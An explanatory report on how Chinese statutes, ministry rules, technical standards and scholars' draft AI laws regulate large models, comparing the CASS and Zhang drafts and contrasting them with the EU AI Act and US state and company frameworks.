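# How Chinese law and legal scholarship approach the security and alignment of large AI models, compared with Western governance debates

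## Who makes Chinese AI rules, and what their main terms mean

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through general statutes on networks and data, ministry rules for particular kinds of AI service, technical standards, and guidance from the Supreme People's Court. It had no general national AI law as of November 2026, according to the business outlet Caixin's report *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation", 2026). Chinese legal scholars have drafted their own versions of such a law, and their disagreements are a fair guide to the choices the government still has to make. The European Union has had a comprehensive AI statute since 2024, while the United States has left most AI governance to its states and to companies.

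A large model (*da moxing*) is an AI model trained on very broad data to do many different tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT. EU law calls such models general-purpose AI models. Alignment means making a large model behave as people intend. Chinese lawyers prefer the term value alignment, which means using training and other technical methods to make the model's behaviour conform to chosen human values.

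### Which texts bind, and whom

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out who may make each kind of rule and which rule prevails when two conflict. NPC Observer, in *NPC 2023* (2023), calls it the country's "statutory constitution" of lawmaking. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes, the State Council's administrative regulations, and the rules of individual ministries. Standards, policy documents, court opinions and academic drafts are outside this hierarchy, so any authority they have comes from elsewhere. The examples below come mostly from a practitioners' overview, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026).

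| Kind of text | Who issues it | An AI example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Ministries, police and courts |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 2025 | Ministries and courts |
| Ministry rule | One or more ministries | The 2023 generative AI measures | The issuing ministries, within their own fields |
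| Mandatory standard (GB) | The national standards authority | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | The regulators in charge of the subject |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | Nobody directly; regulators use it as a yardstick |
| Policy document | Party and government organs | The Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan | Superiors inside the Party and the state, but no court |
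| Court opinion | The Supreme People's Court | The September 2026 opinions on AI disputes | Courts, when they decide cases |
| Scholars' draft | Academics | The model AI law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Nobody |

Most Chinese AI regulation takes the form of ministry rules, which on paper are rather weak. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may make rules only to carry out a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without that footing it may not add to the duties of citizens and companies, or to its own powers. Anyone drafting an AI rule therefore needs a higher text to hang it on, and three statutes have done most of this work:

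- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets security duties for those who build and run networks.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 makes organisations protect data according to how much damage its loss or misuse could do to the state, the economy or the public.
- The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 governs what organisations may do with data about identifiable people, and is the nearest Chinese relative of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

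None of the three was about AI when the legislature passed it. A 14-article amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), it raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added Article 20, on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting algorithm research and the building of AI infrastructure, and to ethics rules and risk monitoring. It places almost no concrete duties on companies, but Legal 500 notes that it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

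If a ministry oversteps, Article 108 lets its superior, the State Council, change or annul the ministry's rule, but no court can do so. Article 110 lets any citizen or company ask the Standing Committee to review a State Council regulation or a local one, but it doesn't cover ministry rules. A company can still sue over a particular fine or refusal, but it can't get a judge to strike down the ministry rule behind it, as a litigant in the EU or the United States might.

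Recommended standards are optional in law but much less so in practice. GB/T 45654-2025, one such standard, states in its introduction that it supports "filing", the registration of a generative AI service with the cyberspace regulator. A company that wants its filing to go through therefore has good reason to treat the recommendations as requirements. How strictly companies must follow them in practice is uncertain. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) that regulators can enforce its stricter clauses while Chinese firms compete so hard and replace their models so fast.

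### The legislature, the regulators and the court

The National People's Congress meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee, a much smaller body that meets about every two months, passes most statutes. A bill normally goes through three rounds of deliberation before the vote, though two are enough if there is broad agreement. On 6 November 2026 alone, the committee adopted several new laws, amended 15 others and ratified the agreement establishing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency.

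The State Council is China's central government, headed by the Premier, and the ministries answer to it. When a subject crosses the boundaries between ministries, Article 92 of the Legislation Law requires either a State Council regulation or a rule that the ministries issue jointly. AI crosses nearly all of these boundaries, so the Cyberspace Administration of China issued its 2023 rule for chatbots and similar services, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, jointly with six other bodies, including the education ministry and the police.

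The Cyberspace Administration leads that group and most other AI rule-making. It is both a state regulator and a Party organ, and its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists this Party office as a principal drafter of the Cybersecurity Law, together with the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. The same organisation also led the writing of the AI rules that rest on that law, takes the filings and punishes those who don't file. Other ministries have narrower roles: the industry ministry both promotes and regulates AI, the market regulator deals with competition and consumers, and the Ministry of Public Security pursues fraud and other crime.

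The legislature still shapes some provisions. *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, traces Article 20 to requests that Standing Committee members, local governments and the public made while the bill was being deliberated.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplies the technical detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential standards body on AI. TC260 also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks. Its drafting groups are large and mixed. The one for GB/T 45654-2025 included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, a research institute of the police ministry and several universities, so firms that must meet the standard helped draft it alongside those who will enforce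 it.

The Supreme People's Court becomes involved when harm leads to a lawsuit. Under Article 119 of the Legislation Law, only this court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecutors' office, may issue interpretations of how judges and prosecutors should apply statutes. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* ranks such interpretations level with State Council regulations. The court's 24-article text on AI disputes, released on 7 September 2026, has the lesser title of "opinions", which is not one of the forms the court reserves for formal interpretations. Judges will still follow it, because the court that wrote it also supervises them. Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had until then sometimes reached different outcomes on the same questions. The opinions draw on the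 Civil Code and other existing statutes, as MLex reported in *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026), and create no new AI law.

### The law institutes, and how their work reaches the government

A few institutions produce most of the legal scholarship that matters for AI legislation. The Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, led the drafting of the first widely discussed model AI law. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, a specialist law university also in Beijing, wrote a rival draft. Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School is in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based; Caixin indexed its November 2026 report under a "Zhejiang University version" of the AI law. Renmin University's law school has traditionally led civil law scholarship, and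 its professor Wang Liming helped to draft the Civil Code that judges now apply to AI harm. Peking and Tsinghua also have leading law schools, and both universities helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025.

Scholars can influence Chinese AI rules in several ways, most directly through commissioned research. The drafters of the CASS model law worked on a government-funded project and said in the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* that they "maintained constant communication with regulatory authorities". The interviewers noted that expert drafts are a typical first step towards legislation in China, but that legislators have relied on them to very different degrees.

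Scholars also take part in rule-making by joining drafting groups. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, is a named drafter of GB/T 45654-2025, which regulators use. She is also a leading figure behind the university's draft, which has no legal force. The Legislation Law provides for expert meetings on bills that raise specialised questions, and the organisers must report the results to the Standing Committee.

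Official media carry ideas to readers inside the Party. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) is a translation of an article on AI and law by the professor Zou Zugeng. The article first appeared in *Guangming Daily*, the Party's newspaper for intellectuals, and then in *Qiushi*, its ideological journal. Publication there shows officials that an argument is acceptable, but does not make it policy. Logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, uses the analyst Matt Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the academics, engineers and think-tank staff among whom much policy takes shape before any leader speaks about it.

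Chinese political advisers, judges and scholars disagree publicly about how to regulate AI. In People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, the political adviser Zhang Yi complained that current rules are scattered and poorly coordinated, and called for a dedicated AI law. In the same article, Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, warned that trying to write perfect rules for a young technology is unrealistic and may stifle it. Scholars can be bolder on points of legal doctrine. In *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, Sun and Yusufu (2026) suggest exploring a "limited legal personality" for AI systems. They wrote the study for a think-tank programme of the World Internet Conference, an organisation with Chinese government backing.

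The limits on what Chinese legal scholars can propose are easier to infer than to document. Article 3 of the Legislation Law places all legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party, and Article 8 requires it to promote the core socialist values, an official list of twelve. A scholar can propose a new AI regulator or say that the present ones overlap. Proposing that the regulator be independent of the Party, or that models be free to criticise the Party, would contradict those articles, and the published drafts propose neither. This omission does not show whether scholars agree with the limits. When a Chinese article on AI law opens with a paragraph of official principles, that paragraph is close to a condition of publication, and the author's own view usually starts after it.

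### What the official terms mean

*Anquan* is the hardest term for English readers because it covers both safety, meaning no accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from attack and from threats to the state. Chinese writers rarely have to choose between the two. The official use of the word rests on Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine that covers politics, the economy, technology and much else, and puts the security of Party rule first. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, Article 3 commits all cybersecurity work to that doctrine. The word sounds more technical in daily regulation. For example, GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to treat the *anquan* of generated content as a primary measure of a model's quality during training.

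Neither "security" nor "safety" fully conveys what *anquan* covers in that same standard. Its Chinese drafters gave it an English title with the words "basic security requirements". CSET changed this to "basic safety requirements" because its translators judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with sabotage. The standard includes some protection against hackers, since providers must inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also includes plenty of protection against harmful errors. But neither English word would lead a reader to expect that the appendix of 31 risks opens with violations of the core socialist values, among them undermining national unity and endangering national security. A sampled answer passes the standard's test only if it contains none of the 31 risks, so an answer that undermines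 national unity fails on *anquan* just as one that discriminates against women does.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses this list to warn that Western researchers who hear Chinese firms pledge "AI safety" may be hearing a promise of political control. The warning is fair, since *anquan* can include political control, but the article also concedes that some of the 31 risks match international standards. The word alone therefore doesn't show which meaning is intended, and one has to look at which risks a text refers to.

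*Kekong*, "controllable", often appears together with *anquan*. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson defended planned export controls on AI as a way to ensure "the safety and controllability" of the technology. The spokesperson also spoke of keeping AI under human control. The CASS drafters understand controllability this way, to mean that people must always be able to supervise and control the system. But an export licence lets a ministry decide who may receive an AI system, and does nothing to help a person switch it off. Officials use the word in both senses, and often only the measure attached to it shows which one applies.

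The remaining principles appear together in Article 3 of the 2023 generative AI measures. There the seven issuing bodies commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and to supervision that is "inclusive and prudent, categorized and graded" (translation by the law firm Han Kun, 2023).

Balancing development and security means pursuing growth and risk control together without sacrificing either. The Cybersecurity Law's wording is slightly different: cybersecurity work "does overall planning for development and security", which does not include the idea of equal weight. Neither version specifies what officials should do when the two aims conflict, so the principle is best read as requiring them to weigh both while leaving the weights open. Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the emphasis has shifted in cycles since 2017, as China's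 view of its own technological and economic position has changed.

"Inclusive and prudent" regulation gives new industries room to experiment while regulators watch and step in where harm appears. "Prudent" refers largely to the regulator's own restraint. The CASS drafters told the University of Cologne that new industries often do not fit existing legal categories, so regulators should be cautious about intervening, provided that security is assured. European readers may associate the word with the precautionary principle, which is almost the reverse because it allows uncertainty about harm to justify restrictions.

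Classified and graded regulation means sorting AI by type and level of risk, with duties to match. Han Kun suggested that the idea may come from the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorts AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. There is some support for this in the case of the CASS model law, since its drafters acknowledge the EU's tiers as an inspiration. The evidence is weaker for the 2023 measures, which contain no tiers of their own and leave the grading to later rules. Their drafters also already had a domestic precedent, because China's Data Security Law used the same Chinese words for its "classified and graded" system of data protection.

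### The European and American texts in outline

Sun and Yusufu compare the three systems as Chinese scholars often do. They describe the EU's framework as strict and risk-based, US rules as flexible and innovation-friendly, and China's approach as giving equal importance to development and security. The descriptions of the EU and the United States are broad but recognisable. The description of China repeats the official principle, which is a statement of the government's aims and gives little information about how its rules work.

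The EU AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones such as software that screens job applicants, and requires transparency in some others. Under separate rules, those who put large models on the market must document them and respect copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, they must also test for that risk and reduce it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these rules for large models.

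The US Congress has passed no general AI statute, but several states have passed AI laws of their own. The most relevant is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require a licence or any approval before release.

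Company safety frameworks are older than these laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe dangerous capability thresholds, such as giving serious help with building biological weapons, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place before a model reaches them. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them and can revise its framework at any time. California now requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives these originally voluntary commitments some legal force there.

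## Choosing between one AI law and many small rules

China's government has planned a general AI law since 2023, while its ministries have continued to regulate AI one problem at a time. Chinese lawyers call the ministries' method "small, fast, agile" legislation (*xiao kuai ling*). A ministry writes a short rule about one problem, such as deepfakes or recommendation algorithms, and revises the rule when it stops working. Most Chinese scholars of AI law want a general statute eventually, but they disagree about when it should come and how much it should contain.

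### The plan for a law, from 2023 to 2026

Every year the State Council and the Standing Committee publish lists of the legislation they plan to work on. The State Council separates the bills it will submit to the Standing Committee that year from those it is only preparing. It listed a draft AI law among the bills in preparation in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. According to Geopolitechs (2025), the State Council now promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". The Standing Committee told the relevant departments to draft such items promptly, but did not say when it would discuss them.

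Zhang Linghan, a leading author of one of the scholars' drafts, denied in the newspaper *Legal Daily* that this was a demotion. According to Geopolitechs, she pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law passed even though it was missing from some annual plans. A law on family education passed under a different title from the one first listed, and rules protecting minors online went in and out of the plans several times before the government adopted them. So a bill can survive being left out of a plan. But Zhang chose only bills that eventually passed, so her examples can't show how often a dropped bill stays dropped.

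Both 2026 plans appeared on 11 May. The State Council's plan has no AI law among the 14 bills to be submitted that year, each listed with the ministry responsible for drafting it, or among the 28 more in preparation. Yet its preface, which National Law Review translated in *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI, which sounds like a return to the idea of one law. Formally, the law had a firmer place in 2023, although the government used weaker language about it then.

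Officials have kept promising a comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the state planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, spoke of speeding up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reported no date, drafting body or finished text from his remarks. Wang also promised more rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so narrower rules will continue whether or not a comprehensive law passes. The Supreme People's Court had taken a similarly practical approach in September. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) reports that the court based its opinions on AI disputes on the express premise that no dedicated AI law existed yet.

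Since 2025 the plans have used the term AI "legislation" (*lifa*) instead of "AI Law". Zheng Zhifeng, who helped write the same draft as Zhang, had warned in 2024 that the two are different, because AI legislation can consist of many texts. A "comprehensive" programme of several statutes would therefore fit the official wording. An entry in the 2027 plan that names a drafting ministry would be much better evidence that a single law is coming.

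### What the scholars' drafts contain

Scholars have drafted AI laws without waiting for a government text, although little of their work may survive in any final law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes a precedent in privacy law. A CASS team finished a draft privacy law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the project then stalled for years. By the time China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in 2021, technology had changed so much that the law bore little resemblance to the 2005 draft. The AI drafts are best read as a record of the options that informed Chinese lawyers take seriously.

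The CASS group published version 1.0 of its Model AI Law in August 2023. Version 1.1 followed in September 2023, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters of version 2.0, released on 16 April 2024, included government advisers on AI legislation. Version 3.0 came out in June 2025.

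The main tool in all of them is a "negative list". In trade and investment law, a negative list names what the state restricts and leaves the rest open. In the CASS version, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the AI regulator would draw up the list, considering how important a product or service is to the economy and society and how much damage would follow if someone attacked, altered or stole it.

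A company would need a permit before it researched, developed or offered anything on the list. To qualify, it would have to be a legal person established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also have to show that it had safety specialists, an ethics review system and technical means of keeping the AI under control. The regulator would have ten working days for an initial review of the application and 45 days for the full review, with a possible ten-day extension. The company would have to apply again if a technical improvement changed the risks.

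For large models, that last requirement could be the most burdensome. Developers replace their models every few months, so a listed model might spend a good part of its commercial life waiting for approval. But the draft does not specify whether large models would be on the list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, argued in DigiChina's forum that whether the draft strikes the right balance depends on exactly what the regulator lists, which the drafters left open.

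The first version was also stricter than the phrase "negative list" suggests, because every provider of unlisted AI still had to file with the regulator within ten working days of launch. The drafters relaxed this in 2024. According to Zhou Hui, the CASS scholar who leads the group, only providers with more than a certain number of users would have to file, and companies that only do research and development outside the list would be exempt. His account appears in Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility", 2024), a collection of short essays by members of both drafting groups.

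The competing draft by Zhang's group, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, translated by CSET), appeared in March 2024. It contains no negative list and creates no new licence. Under Article 49, a company needs a licence only if a statute or a State Council regulation requires one. The article does not mention ministry rules, so the Cyberspace Administration could not create a licence through its own rules.

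Instead of permits, Zhang's group proposed extra duties for providers of "critical AI". This category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with serious effects on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (the drafters' term for large models) above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Providers would have to register within seven working days after the authorities notified them of this status. They would also have to set up a security department, name a responsible person, assess risks every year, and have an emergency plan that could include interrupting the system.

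| Question | CASS Model Law | Draft by Zhang's group |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates? | A new National AI Office (1.0, Art. 12) | Existing ministries, each in its own field, with a body to coordinate them (Arts. 58–59) |
| Who needs permission in advance? | Anyone researching, developing or offering AI on the negative list (1.0, Arts. 23–30) | Only those who need a licence under another statute or State Council regulation (Art. 49) |
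| What must large-model developers do? | Manage security risks, set up a mostly external supervisory body and publish a yearly social responsibility report (1.0, Art. 43) | Meet the critical-AI duties above a size threshold (Arts. 50–57); use value alignment and report safety assessments if the AI is "general" (Art. 77) |
| What relief do open-source developers get? | Encouragement in 1.0 (Art. 16); reduced or no liability on conditions in 2.0 (Art. 71) | Free open-source AI falls outside the law (Art. 95) |
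| Who pays for harm? | Developers and providers that breach their duties, unless they prove they were not at fault (1.0, Art. 66) | Providers that breach their duties; for critical AI, providers that cannot prove they were not at fault (Art. 85) |
| What is the highest company fine? | RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (1.0, Art. 61) | RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Art. 82) |

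The two groups disagree most about the regulator. Zhou Hui argues that AI needs a single office because too many agencies already supervise it, a situation Chinese officials call "nine dragons managing the water". The CASS group told the University of Cologne that it also wants matching offices in the provinces and some cities. Zhang's group would keep the current division of work among ministries. Cheng Ying, a government researcher who worked on that draft, noted in the same collection that the EU had set up an AI Office and that general models don't fit neatly within any one regulator's field, but she recommended only that the law leave room for later institutional reform. Her position would be easier to enact, because a new office would have to take work away from the Cyberspace Administration and existing regulators rarely welcome such a loss.

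The two groups treat open-source AI differently, though both recognise the trade-off involved. Under CASS version 2.0, someone who shares a module of code is not liable for the damage it causes if they have clearly disclosed what it does and its security risks. For a complete AI system, a court may reduce or cancel the provider's liability only if the provider proves that it has proper governance and safety measures in place. Han Xuzhi, a member of Zhang's group, argued in the collection that the provider of an open model cannot really control what other people do with it, and the group's draft excludes free open-source AI from the law altogether. Taken literally, this would let a company escape all the duties on critical AI by giving away a very powerful model. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

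Both texts give companies considerable protection. Under the CASS draft, the regulator would publish a list of minor offences it would not punish. Both texts propose more lenient treatment for companies with a working compliance system, even in criminal cases. Zhang's group would also let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment, as long as they marked the source and did not unreasonably harm the owner.

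Support for industry has grown with each CASS version. The drafters' summary of the latest one, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, describes tax incentives for small firms and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. It also mentions whistleblower protection and a procedure for checking whether old and new rules still suit the technology.

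Zhejiang University's law school and three legislative and digital-law institutes published a third text in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* ("Zhejiang University's proposed AI law is out: how to draw legal boundaries for AI", 2026) says the draft is meant to settle whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence and seek redress. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also addresses companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms.

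In 2023, the CASS drafters were mainly trying to address a shortage of AI law in China. Three years later, one of the main arguments for a new draft is that companies complain about having to satisfy the same requirement twice.

### Whether the small rules should come first

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS institute as Zhou Hui, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In a July 2026 interview with *Legal Daily*, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* ("China proposes speeding up legislation for the healthy development of AI"), he said that China should legislate for separate fields first and write a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. One reason he gives is that small rules have already dealt with algorithms, chatbots and the misuse of facial recognition. Another is that AI raises different problems in hospitals than in banks, so he expects a statute that tries to cover everything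 to end up as empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments can supply material for a better law later.

The piecemeal method has some support from the other side of the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied the regulation of self-driving vehicles and financial AI. They found that regulators in both fields had moved from local pilots to national standards, adjusting the rules on the way. The researchers also worked on the CASS Model Law, so they had no obvious interest in praising the piecemeal method. However, cars and banking had established regulators long before AI arrived, while a chatbot that both gives medical advice and writes software has no obvious regulator.

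Zhi would judge when to pass a general AI law by whether legislators understand how AI develops, how industries actually use it, and how existing rules and regulators perform. He says that how industries use AI determines what the law should regulate and how strictly. These three conditions are sensible, but he offers no test for deciding when legislators have met them. The first is especially difficult to meet because AI researchers can't agree on where the technology is heading, so a legislature that took it literally could wait indefinitely. China is much closer to meeting the third, since it has several years of filings and penalties to study.

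He also concedes more to the other camp than his conclusion suggests. One of his priorities for the next three to five years is to move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking legislation, which is close to what Zhou Hui wants. In the 2024 collection, Zhou complained that the existing AI rules rank too low, which limits their scope and the tools regulators can use. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry may write only warnings, public criticism and modest fines into its own rules, so a 50-million-yuan fine needs higher-ranking legislation.

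Han Xuzhi gives an example of how piecemeal rules distort coverage. He argues that the Cyberspace Administration's rules deal with AI *services* because its mandate goes no further. Surgical robots and self-driving cars are *products*, so the rules don't cover them, even if the AI inside them raises the same problems. The Cyberspace Administration can't close this gap itself, however quickly it drafts new rules.

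Cheng Ying reports that many companies find it hard to tell where the safety assessment of a large model ends and the ethics review begins, and they end up doing some of the work twice. The CASS group criticized the present rules more generally, describing them to the University of Cologne as "patches" and its own law as a "tailored suit".

The drafters know that a single AI law would still leave gaps, though. Cheng recommends provisions that are "coarse rather than fine", with self-driving cars and medical AI left to sector laws. Zheng Zhifeng adds that the law should leave out issues on which lawyers have not agreed, such as who owns data. The drafters therefore accept much of Zhi's point about variety. However, their 2024 text covers more than this advice suggests, with a chapter on nine special uses, from court software to social-media bots.

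Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, proposes a compromise between the two camps. In the same *Legal Daily* interview, he says the law should concentrate on a two-layer framework. One layer would identify the social values and rights that everyone in the AI industry must take seriously. The other would settle who has the power to decide each kind of problem, and by what procedure. Those decision-makers could then set detailed duties later.

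A statute can settle a dispute between ministries over their powers, which a ministry can't settle in its own favour by rule because it may not enlarge its own powers that way. The weakness of Dai's proposal is that companies would learn who would regulate them before they learned what to do. A thin law could also pass easily because it had postponed every hard question. Much would depend on whether it set deadlines for the rules that had to follow, and Dai doesn't mention any.

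Other scholars think the drafting will go wrong unless legislators first agree on the law's purpose. Wang Yi, also of the CASS Institute of Law, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rethinking the purpose of AI legislation around trust", 2026) that China's scattered rules leave gaps in some places and overlap in others because they lack a common aim. She proposes trust as that aim and wants a single law built around it. The idea is appealing, but trust is hard to legislate for. Even under such a law, a regulator choosing between a quick launch and a longer safety test would still have to weigh speed against safety.

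Xu Wei and Zhang Limei make a more practical suggestion in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI legislation: the EU's experience and China's path", 2024). They want the law to define a clear minimum of safety, partly so that officials cannot treat every AI question as a security question and hold back industry. Because *anquan* covers so much in the Chinese system, such a definition would limit regulators, but the legislature would have to be persuaded to adopt it.

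### The European test

The EU chose one comprehensive law, and Chinese scholars watch it closely. In 2025, a group of deputies to the National People's Congress proposed an AI law with categories for prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks and low-risk systems. Geopolitechs, which reported the proposal, would nevertheless be "genuinely surprised" if China adopted a law resembling the EU AI Act.

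Events in 2026 strengthened the case for caution. The Act's main duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

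Europe's experience strongly supports Zhi's argument. European legislators fixed the duties before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet them, then had to pass another law to change when they applied. In China, by contrast, the standards committee and regulators had several years of practice with large models before the legislature wrote any general duties. If a Chinese AI law now adopted the requirements tested in that period, companies would at least know what they meant.

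But the Omnibus postponed only part of the Act. The EU's bans had applied since February 2025 and its duties on large models since August 2025, and both stayed in force. A comprehensive law can therefore take effect in stages, and one failed timetable is a poor reason to have no law at all. This evidence supports Dai's idea fairly well, since the EU created its AI Office while the detailed high-risk rules were still unfinished. The bans support it less, because they are firm, substantive rules of the kind that a pure framework would leave for later.

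The CASS negative list would avoid one European difficulty, because the regulator could add or remove items without the statute having to be amended whenever technology changed. But companies would face uncertainty at the start. Zhou Hui himself rejected general risk tiers because vague criteria would upset companies' plans and raise their costs, and an unwritten list would have the same effects until the regulator published it. Once the regulator was revising the list every year or so, China would again be governing much of AI through small, fast rules, though with a much stronger statute behind them.

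European experience also gives little reason to expect that one law will end overlap. As Zheng Zhifeng observes in the 2024 collection, the AI Act leaves personal data to the General Data Protection Regulation, so companies must work with both. A Chinese AI law would likewise be added to the three existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. It could remove duplication only by requiring regulators to accept one another's assessments or by merging those assessments. Cheng Ying's call for a unified system of assessment and review would therefore address companies' complaints more directly than a comprehensive law by itself.

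### The American test

In the United States, small rules have multiplied without anyone to reconcile them, and companies complain that they may have to satisfy dozens of different state regimes, including California's. They would prefer federal pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order doesn't repeal those laws, which only Congress or a court can displace.

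The ten-year ban is a warning against treating fragmentation as the main problem. It would have produced uniformity by stopping the states from regulating AI, with no general federal AI statute to replace their laws. Companies would have faced fewer rules and the public would have had less protection, so the senators who opposed the ban were not necessarily defending a patchwork for its own sake. Chinese drafters likewise need to argue for what a single law should contain, because uniformity alone is a weak argument for one.

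China can reduce fragmentation more easily than the United States can. American states have their own legislative powers, which the federal government can't simply take back, but China's State Council can overrule its ministries. If two ministries demand the same safety report, the State Council could stop this quickly without an AI law. Companies still have to complain about such duplication, perhaps because each ministry has reasons to keep its own procedure and nobody above them has made the matter a priority. If so, a new statute might not change much either.

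Ministries cannot solve the problem of legal rank themselves. They need authority from a higher law to create new licences, large fines and general rules on liability. European and American experience does not weaken this part of the drafters' case. A short statute could supply that authority without imitating the EU AI Act. Geopolitechs expects something similar, an intermediate form between a full AI law and the present collection of measures.

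People in each country have also begun to cite the other's approach in their own debates. According to Geopolitechs, American companies and policy advocates have cited the absence of a national AI law in China as a reason for the United States to regulate lightly. Cheng Ying made the corresponding argument in the 2024 collection. She pointed out that President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed disclosure duties only on models more capable than GPT-4, and urged China, as a country still catching up, to regulate other models lightly. Her advice may still be sound, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the order she cited.

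## Deciding whether to regulate the model, the service or the use

Whether China adopts one AI law or twenty short rules, each must specify what triggers its duties. Suppose one company trains a large model, another turns it into a chatbot, and an employer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants. A law can regulate the model, for example by requiring the developer to test it for dangerous abilities. It can regulate the service by requiring the chatbot company to filter the answers. Or it can regulate the use by requiring the employer to check every rejection.

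Rules on models can take effect before anyone is hurt, and they deal with a problem once instead of separately in every hospital and bank. But the regulator has to guess at uses that nobody has thought of yet. Rules on use require less guessing because people already know what can go wrong in an area such as hiring, but an employer can't see inside the model and usually couldn't repair it. Rules on services are a compromise, because the chatbot company deals with the public and can change what the public sees, even if somebody else trained the model.

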